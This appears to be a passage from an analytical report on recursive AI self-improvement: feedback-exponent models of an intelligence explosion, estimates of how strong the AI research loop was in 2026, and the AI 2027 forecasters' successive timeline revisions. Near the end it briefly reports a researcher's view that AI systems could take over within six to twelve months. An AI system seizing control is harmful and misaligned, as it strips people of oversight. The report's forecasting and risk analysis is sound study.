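The equation leaves out everything that comes from outside the loop, such as extra researchers and computing power. The economist Charles Jones included research labour, L, in a 1995 model that many later studies of AI have adopted:

dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

Here δ is a constant, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If L grows exponentially at rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at λn/(1 − φ). Exponential progress can therefore continue even when the feedback alone is too weak to sustain it. For example, if φ is 0.2, λ is 1 and research labour grows by 40% a year, technology grows by 50% a year. If research labour stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

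Now suppose that AI does part of the research and its share is 0.4, meaning that 1% more AI labour adds 0.4% to total research effort. Suppose also that the amount of AI labour is proportional to both A and computing power, and that computing power and the number of researchers each grow by 40% a year. This raises the feedback exponent from 0.2 to 0.6, and the growth rate climbs from 50% to 100% a year and stays there. If AI's share is 0.6, the rate settles at 200%. The share has to reach 0.8, which brings the exponent to 1, for the growth rate to keep rising as long as the inputs grow.

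Partial automation can thus raise the growth rate once, from one constant level to a higher one. Growth is superexponential while the rate is rising and exponential afterwards. A tool that makes researchers twice as productive but never improves does even less. In the same example, it doubles the growth rate at first, but the rate then gradually returns to 50%, and the technology ends up about 2.4 times as advanced as it would have been without the tool.

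### Eth and Davidson's condition

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI systems do all AI research and that the amount of hardware is fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software. They define r as the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

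They illustrate the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one AI researcher, and its first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two finish them in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and the doublings keep getting longer. The tipping point is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

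Their r can be converted to the feedback exponent. If E is the total research done so far, then A = E^r, and E grows in proportion to A because the AI systems do the research. Differentiating gives dA/dt proportional to A^(2−1/r), so

φ = 2 − 1/r

Growth is superexponential when r is above 1, but jerk is already positive once r passes 2/3. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, between the two thresholds, and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they say may be similar to the current growth of AI capability from all sources combined.

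The table gives their estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI, with the corresponding values of φ.

| Evidence | r | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.3 (0.75 to 1.6) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |
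| Best guess for AI software | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.75 |
| Best guess with hardware fixed | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |

Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition figure most. They raised it because it leaves out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, each of which they thought might double r. They then lowered the result because researchers' computing power grew every year in the historical data. These adjustments are judgment calls. The final range runs from straight-line growth to a steep hyperbola, so it is hard to conclude much from it except that an explosion is possible, though they considered one reasonably likely.

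### The time each cycle takes

The equation treats feedback as continuous, but AI developers have to train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Take φ = 2 with c and the starting level both equal to 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If the improvement arrives once per unit of time instead, each level is the previous level plus its square:

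1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806

This is faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date. Reaching infinity takes infinitely many cycles, so reaching it by a finite date requires the cycles to shrink quickly enough that their total length is finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet this condition because they add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit.

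Ord doubts that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Software that directs an existing model can improve in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He therefore expects strong feedback to produce superexponential growth without a singularity.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the cycle. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They think the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They could be right about a long period of acceleration, but even a small minimum training time rules out the infinitely many doublings in a finite time that their model predicts.

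Measurements of today's feedback can't show how the process will end. If dA/dt is proportional to A·ln A, the growth rate keeps rising but A never reaches infinity in finite time. Over a limited range, this equation looks much like one with a constant φ slightly above 1. Ord points out that whether a singularity occurs depends on the returns at every future level. A feedback exponent above 1 today shows only that the loop is currently strong enough to raise the growth rate. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, because physical limits eventually weaken the feedback.

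### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In this report's terms, that requires φ to be above 1 once AI's help with research is counted.

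Their calculation follows one turn of the loop. Algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability) and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so they assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, ECI. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

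The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. If those 16 points account for the whole fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos, research effort doubled every eight points, or rose by about 9% per point. The loop would then have 4.5/8, or about 56%, of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop may be weaker still.

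A strength of 0.56 is enough for positive jerk but not for superexponential growth. If outside inputs stopped growing, φ would be between 0.56 and 1 (assuming that doubling research effort at most doubles the immediate pace of discovery), so the jerk of algorithmic efficiency would be positive, but its growth rate would fall.

ECI points cancel out of the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the units used for capability. It is sensitive to two poorly known numbers, the productivity gain and the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress of up to tenfold a year. This table repeats their calculation with other values.

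| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. However, these are averages over 16 points, and the feedback appears to have been getting stronger. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 15% and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would already be slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

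Naam was more sceptical. In a guest post in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is comparable, his estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the economics paper's main calculation. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a productivity gain of 1.6, which Todd cited in spring, gives 0.19 in the table. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore depend on how much one believes Anthropic's staff.

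These estimates all predate METR's November findings about Anthropic. Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025, Ord wrote in August 2026, and Naam's post and the current version of the economics paper date from September. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises one of Naam's arguments as saying that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. The November figures undermine that argument, but they don't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

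Even a loop that can't sustain itself multiplies progress from outside. If its strength is L, each unit of outside progress brings L more, then L², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − L). A loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself therefore doubles the pace of progress in the long run. METR's guesses imply that AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4. The true strength could be higher if the pace is still climbing towards its long-run level, or lower if part of the gain is temporary.

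Anthropic's own warning threshold could also be met without superexponential growth. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That definition requires the pace of progress to double, which a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually achieve.

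### Diminishing returns

Research in most fields gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI research can be an exception only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

The economics paper's assumption that doubling research effort doubles efficiency may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were now growing tenfold a year while efficiency still tripled, each doubling of effort would bring less than half a doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues chose the lower growth rate for research effort partly because their figure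 for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents used much computing power.

Naam argues that diminishing returns make each gain in capability speed up research by less than the one before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But an explosion can still happen when ideas get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's example of one, every doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before.

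*Lossy self-improvement* (2026) predicts a different kind of loss, in which AI agents increasingly repeat one another's work as their number grows. In Jones's model, this would mean a low λ. The essay also predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, although that depends on how progress is measured.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their progress depends on how many chips they have as well as how fast they think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments and researchers' work are hard to substitute for each other, a shortage of computing power soon limits how much AI labour can speed up research.

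Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally to research output, so that doubling AI labour with fixed computing power raises output by only 41%. The effective r would then halve, and the image recognition estimate would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, well below the threshold. If every experiment also needed less computing power as software improved, the same chips could run more experiments, and the full 1.4 would apply again. Eth and Davidson think this effect might be enough to sustain fast progress.

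They are right only if small or cheap experiments remain informative. In favour of this, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. On the other hand, past improvements may have worked only because training runs kept getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

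C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until T also increases. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has indeed been faster at large scale, though not that reality is anywhere near this extreme. One attempt to measure how well researchers' labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

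The same uncertainty affects how to interpret METR's November result. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's faster progress to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but that doesn't tell us whether computing power for experiments did. If it grew much faster, more of the acceleration may have come from outside the loop.

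Computing power can also be part of the feedback, because better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops can make acceleration self-sustaining even when the algorithmic loop is too weak to do so alone. They left the economic loops out of their estimate of the feedback's current strength, partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

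### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that AI can't do can also stall progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing needed by 45%, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. The growth rate therefore rises while AI improves the first process, then falls unless AI learns to improve the second too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a growth spurt.

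Naam thinks much of AI research still needs people. He notes that OpenAI's models, working without help, succeeded only 86% of the time even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. By these figures, AI research was not yet fully automated, but the loop gets stronger well before full automation if people spend their time on the steps that AI can't do.

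Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues that the remaining steps could take little time. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. In both fields, he says, a persistent system can find many results that people have overlooked. The comparison fits code optimisation, where a computer can check results quickly, but it fits less well for choosing a new architecture or training method, which may require an expensive training run to test.

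Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes how AI can generate mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on them. Tasks without such checks depend more on human data or on real-world experience, which is slow to gather. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, since the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones doing so.

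## How the shape of the curve changes forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to date the point at which AI takes over the work of improving AI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. According to Eli Lifland, one of its authors, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. (A forecaster's median is the date with an even chance of the event on either side.)

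When *AI 2027* was published, the people who made its accompanying forecast gave median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, all later than the title suggests. According to a reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, each still thought 2027 or so was the most likely single year. These claims are compatible because a forecast that allows for very late dates has a median later than its most likely year.

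### From a time horizon to a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such a system, then adds time for the system to become fast and cheap. The central estimate for this added time is four months, with a range from half a month to 30 months.

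The method needs a present horizon, a required horizon, a present doubling time and a rule for how the doubling time changes. In *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which sets out the original model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last if growth is superexponential, and 10% more if growth is slower than exponential. The forecasters gave superexponential growth a significant probability and slower-than-exponential growth a smaller one.

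Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and has to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. If each takes four months, the horizon gets there in 28 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the seven doublings take

4 + 3.6 + 3.2 + 2.9 + 2.6 + 2.4 + 2.1 = about 21 months

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the doublings take about 16 months in total. If each takes 10% more time, they take about 38 months. All four forecasts start from the same horizon and the same first doubling time.

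In general, if the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take

D(1 − (1 − s)^n)/s

If the first doubling takes time D and each later doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, the total time for n doublings approaches D/s as n grows. With D at four months, infinitely many doublings take 40 months if s is 10% and 20 months if s is 20%. A forecaster who chooses the 10% rule therefore sets the date when the projected horizon becomes infinite before looking at any further data.

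The smooth curve that follows this rule is a hyperbola,

H = H₀(1 − st/D)^(−q), where q = −ln 2/ln(1 − s)

H₀ is the present horizon and t is time in months. For 10% shrinkage, q is about 6.6, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of 1.15. This is only slightly above the threshold of 1, but if it lasts, the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years.

The rule also changes how much the required horizon matters. Nobody knows whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one year or a hundred. With constant four-month doublings, raising the requirement from one year to a hundred delays the date by 27 months. With 10% shrinkage, the delay is under ten months because the later doublings take less time.

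### Why the data separate the curves late

The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes under each rule, starting from a doubling time of four months.

| Months | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 18 | 15 | 23 | 51 | about 1,300 |
| 24 | 31 | 64 | about 400 | infinite |

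After a year, the horizons predicted by the constant and 10% rules differ by a factor of 1.3, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of 4.3. The two curves take about 22 months to separate by that much, and by then the faster one has passed 2,000 hours. An analyst who relied on one model's horizon to tell the curves apart might have no useful warning.

Several models over a longer period give only a little more information. The doubling times from Lee's list were 6.3, 3.7 and 3.0 months. The first drop averages about 18% per doubling and the second about 10%, which happens to match the AI 2027 rule. However, Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain that doubling times could equally have been getting longer.

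### Reasons for expecting shorter doublings

The measurements fit several rules, so the forecasters relied partly on arguments about what long tasks require. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* suggests that an AI system that can plan and correct itself over a month of work needs little extra ability to do so over two months, while going from one hour to two may require more new skill. People seem to find going from one-month to two-month projects a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The forecasters doubted this would carry over to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

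AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that people don't seem to have time horizons in the way AI systems do. Every day, teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, so the length of a piece of work is a poor measure of the intelligence behind it. The argument for an eventually infinite horizon supports the same conclusion.

These are good reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter at some point. They don't show that the shortening has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2% or 20%. Some of the ability that makes long projects manageable may also come only after many more doublings at the old rate.

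Early results favoured a faster pace. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, by a blogger who was helping the project with its writing, reported that OpenAI's newest models matched the faster curve the project had predicted. The models were above METR's seven-month trend, but a constant doubling time of about four months would also have put them there.

The case for superexponential growth looks stronger for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks; its author had expected them to be four times longer. It argues that growth on these tasks is already superexponential. This is plausible, since a system that can easily test its work can correct mistakes as it goes, which makes longer tasks less risky. On randomly chosen tasks inside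 AI companies, however, it estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

At four months per doubling, a 20-fold difference shifts a forecast by about 17 months and a threefold difference by about six. The choice of tasks can therefore move a forecast by as much as the choice of curve.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) objected to both branches of the model. titotal, a pseudonymous critic, argued that the reasons for superexponential growth didn't justify the chosen curve, and that the supposedly exponential branch wasn't exponential because the model let AI speed up research along the way. titotal also objected to missing variables and misleading graphs of the model. Lifland read the article for errors before it came out. titotal thought Lifland's revised model met some of the objections, but that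 most still stood.

The most damaging problem is easy to reproduce. The figures below are the months needed to reach a 2,000-hour horizon from three starting points, if the first doubling takes four months in each case.

| Starting horizon | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 | 21 |
| 1 minute | 67 | 33 |
| 15 milliseconds | 115 | 38 |

Under the 10% rule, a system that can manage 15 milliseconds of work is just 17 months behind one that can manage 16 hours. The rule starts the shrinking from whatever the horizon is on the day of the forecast, so the 40-month limit applies to any system. The forecast hardly depends on a system's present ability, so measuring that ability adds little information.

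In the forum discussion, a reader compared starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours. One of the model's makers conceded that the result was probably wrong. He said he would give strongly superexponential growth a much lower probability if horizons were still as short as 15 milliseconds, so the parameters implicitly depended on the current level. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast for 2025, but it means the model contains a judgment about 2025 and isn't a general law of how horizons grow.

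AI Futures Project's later reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, says that some of titotal's points helped in developing the next model, which it calls a significant restructuring. The forecasters also defended the substance of their warning. Lifland's revised models had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

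Kokotajlo has said that the group had formed its views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its graph, so the model is better read as a way of putting those views into numbers. It shows which assumptions produce the early dates, but someone who doubts those assumptions has little reason to accept its forecasts.

### How the project revised its model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, released at the end of 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. The main milestone was now an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

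In this version the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much more or less effective compute must grow for each doubling of the horizon than for the last. If each doubling needs 10% less growth than the last, on a logarithmic scale, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and the first doubling takes four months, that level is about 2,150 times the present one. Effective compute reaches it later if the supply of chips slows down, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

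A lead author on METR's time horizon work warned that changing this one parameter can move the forecast date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. The parameter is barely measurable, yet a disagreement over its value can change the model's forecast by 22 years.

Press reports presented the new dates as a delay. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030" and his remark that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In January, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the coverage contained substantial errors. To reduce confusion, the project's website began showing results from Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's.

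AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, shifting Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

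To estimate roughly how much these changes matter, we can assume that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours when it came out in February 2026, and count 2,000 hours as a year.

| Kokotajlo's assumptions | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-month doubling, three-year horizon | September 2031 | June 2029 |
| 4-month doubling, one-year horizon | September 2029 | May 2028 |

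The new assumptions bring the date forward by two years with constant doublings and by about one year with shrinking ones. In the second row, the two columns still differ by 16 months. Kokotajlo's published medians are much closer to the right-hand column, but his full model also includes feedback from AI research, so the match doesn't mean he used this rule.

### Replacing the horizon with productivity

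By August the project wanted a measure that depended less on the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

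If each of those doublings took 10% less time than the last, the date would be February 2028, only three months earlier. Shape matters less here because so few doublings remain. (The full model does let the doublings shorten as an automated coder gets closer.)

Most of the uncertainty is now about the present level of uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's estimates, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With his other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 would put an automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would put it in September 2027. A better survey could narrow that range now, but determining the curvature of the horizon trend will take several more doublings.

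The group combined this method with the horizon and with AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's index. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

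| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median for an automated coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. The early dates are close together, but the late ones are 40 years apart. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and his model's was December 2028. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

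### The forecasts after METR's November assessment

Within a week of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the project made its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

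They put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace, which was surprisingly large. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they had judged overall progress to be 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, with research uplift among the measures furthest behind. Such a large reversal in three months is probably due more to METR's new information about Anthropic than to a sudden change in the technology.

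They tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | late 2027 |
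| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method is the most informative about the role of shape because it assumes that the recent pace will not increase further. It still gives a date in 2027. A single trend break to a steeper line is therefore enough to produce the headline forecast, if the estimates of the line's slope and the required level of research taste are right. Continued acceleration makes the date several months earlier.

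The earliest date in the table is the least secure. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which were rare in the original model. They may have been rare because the real world has unusual parameters, or because the model leaves something out. The researchers looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model forecast slower progress, because the remaining histories had been speeding up less steeply.

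At the lower end of METR's range, Anthropic's total pace is only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Zvi reports Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. That would remove much of the reason for the revision.

Other people changed their forecasts less, or had already changed them. In a later post, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and argues that forecasters should have updated months earlier based on what the companies were saying. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace.

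### Slower forecasts and their record

Forecasting panels have generally expected slower progress than occurred. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

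Todd includes his own forecast from March 2025, which was too slow even though he had called it a continuation of the trend. A forecast can be too slow because it assumes too long a doubling time, even if it is right about whether doubling times shrink. The record is therefore a reason to distrust long doubling times, and only indirectly a reason to favour superexponential curves. It also covers a single 18-month period in which the same few developments affected nearly every prediction, so it is closer to one test than to many.

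Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the horizons he estimated for real work at OpenAI, which also grew more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. If he is right, an extrapolation from benchmarks can predict benchmark results accurately and still give the wrong date for an AI that replaces engineers.

### Forecasting with several curves

When the data don't show which curve is right, a forecaster can give each one a weight and publish the weights. Suppose the doubling time starts at four months, and the forecaster gives 50% to it staying constant, 40% to it shrinking by 10% with each doubling, and 10% to it lengthening by 10% with each doubling. Starting from 16 hours, these curves reach 2,000 hours after 28, 21 and 38 months. The weighted average is 26 months, which matches none of the curves. The forecaster would be more useful to readers by reporting a 40% chance of reaching 2,000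 hours within two years, and that this chance comes entirely from the assumption that doubling times shrink.

Stating the weights also shows how slowly the evidence should change them. Suppose the horizon grows tenfold in a year and is measured about as precisely as Opus 4.5's was. This is almost exactly what the shrinking curve predicts, yet the curve's weight should rise only from 40% to about 46%. If the horizon instead grows 50-fold in 18 months, the weight should rise to about 89%.

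That second figure reflects too much confidence, because the list leaves out a steeper exponential. A constant doubling time of 3.2 months also produces 50-fold growth in 18 months. The forecaster can separate the two explanations by counting the doublings in successive years. The steeper exponential gives about 3.8 a year, while the shrinking rule gives 3.4 in the first year and 5.3 in the second. The forecaster should have given the steeper exponential some weight from the start, especially after the 2024 trend break.

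The project's November forecast allows a quicker check. If AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace did rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, METR could repeat its assessment in May 2027. It should find a contribution still near 1.7 if the gain has stopped growing, about 2.2 if the gain has grown by the same amount again, and about 3.5 if the part above 1 has multiplied by the same factor again. METR's current uncertainty is too wide to separate neighbouring cases clearly, but METR could probably tell the first from the last.

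The AI Futures Project told a reader on its blog that it expected a year of new measurements to narrow its range of forecast dates on average, but that slower progress could widen it. Growth in chips and research staff is likely to slow in later years, so each doubling would take longer, and a small disagreement about how many doublings remain would produce a wider range of dates.
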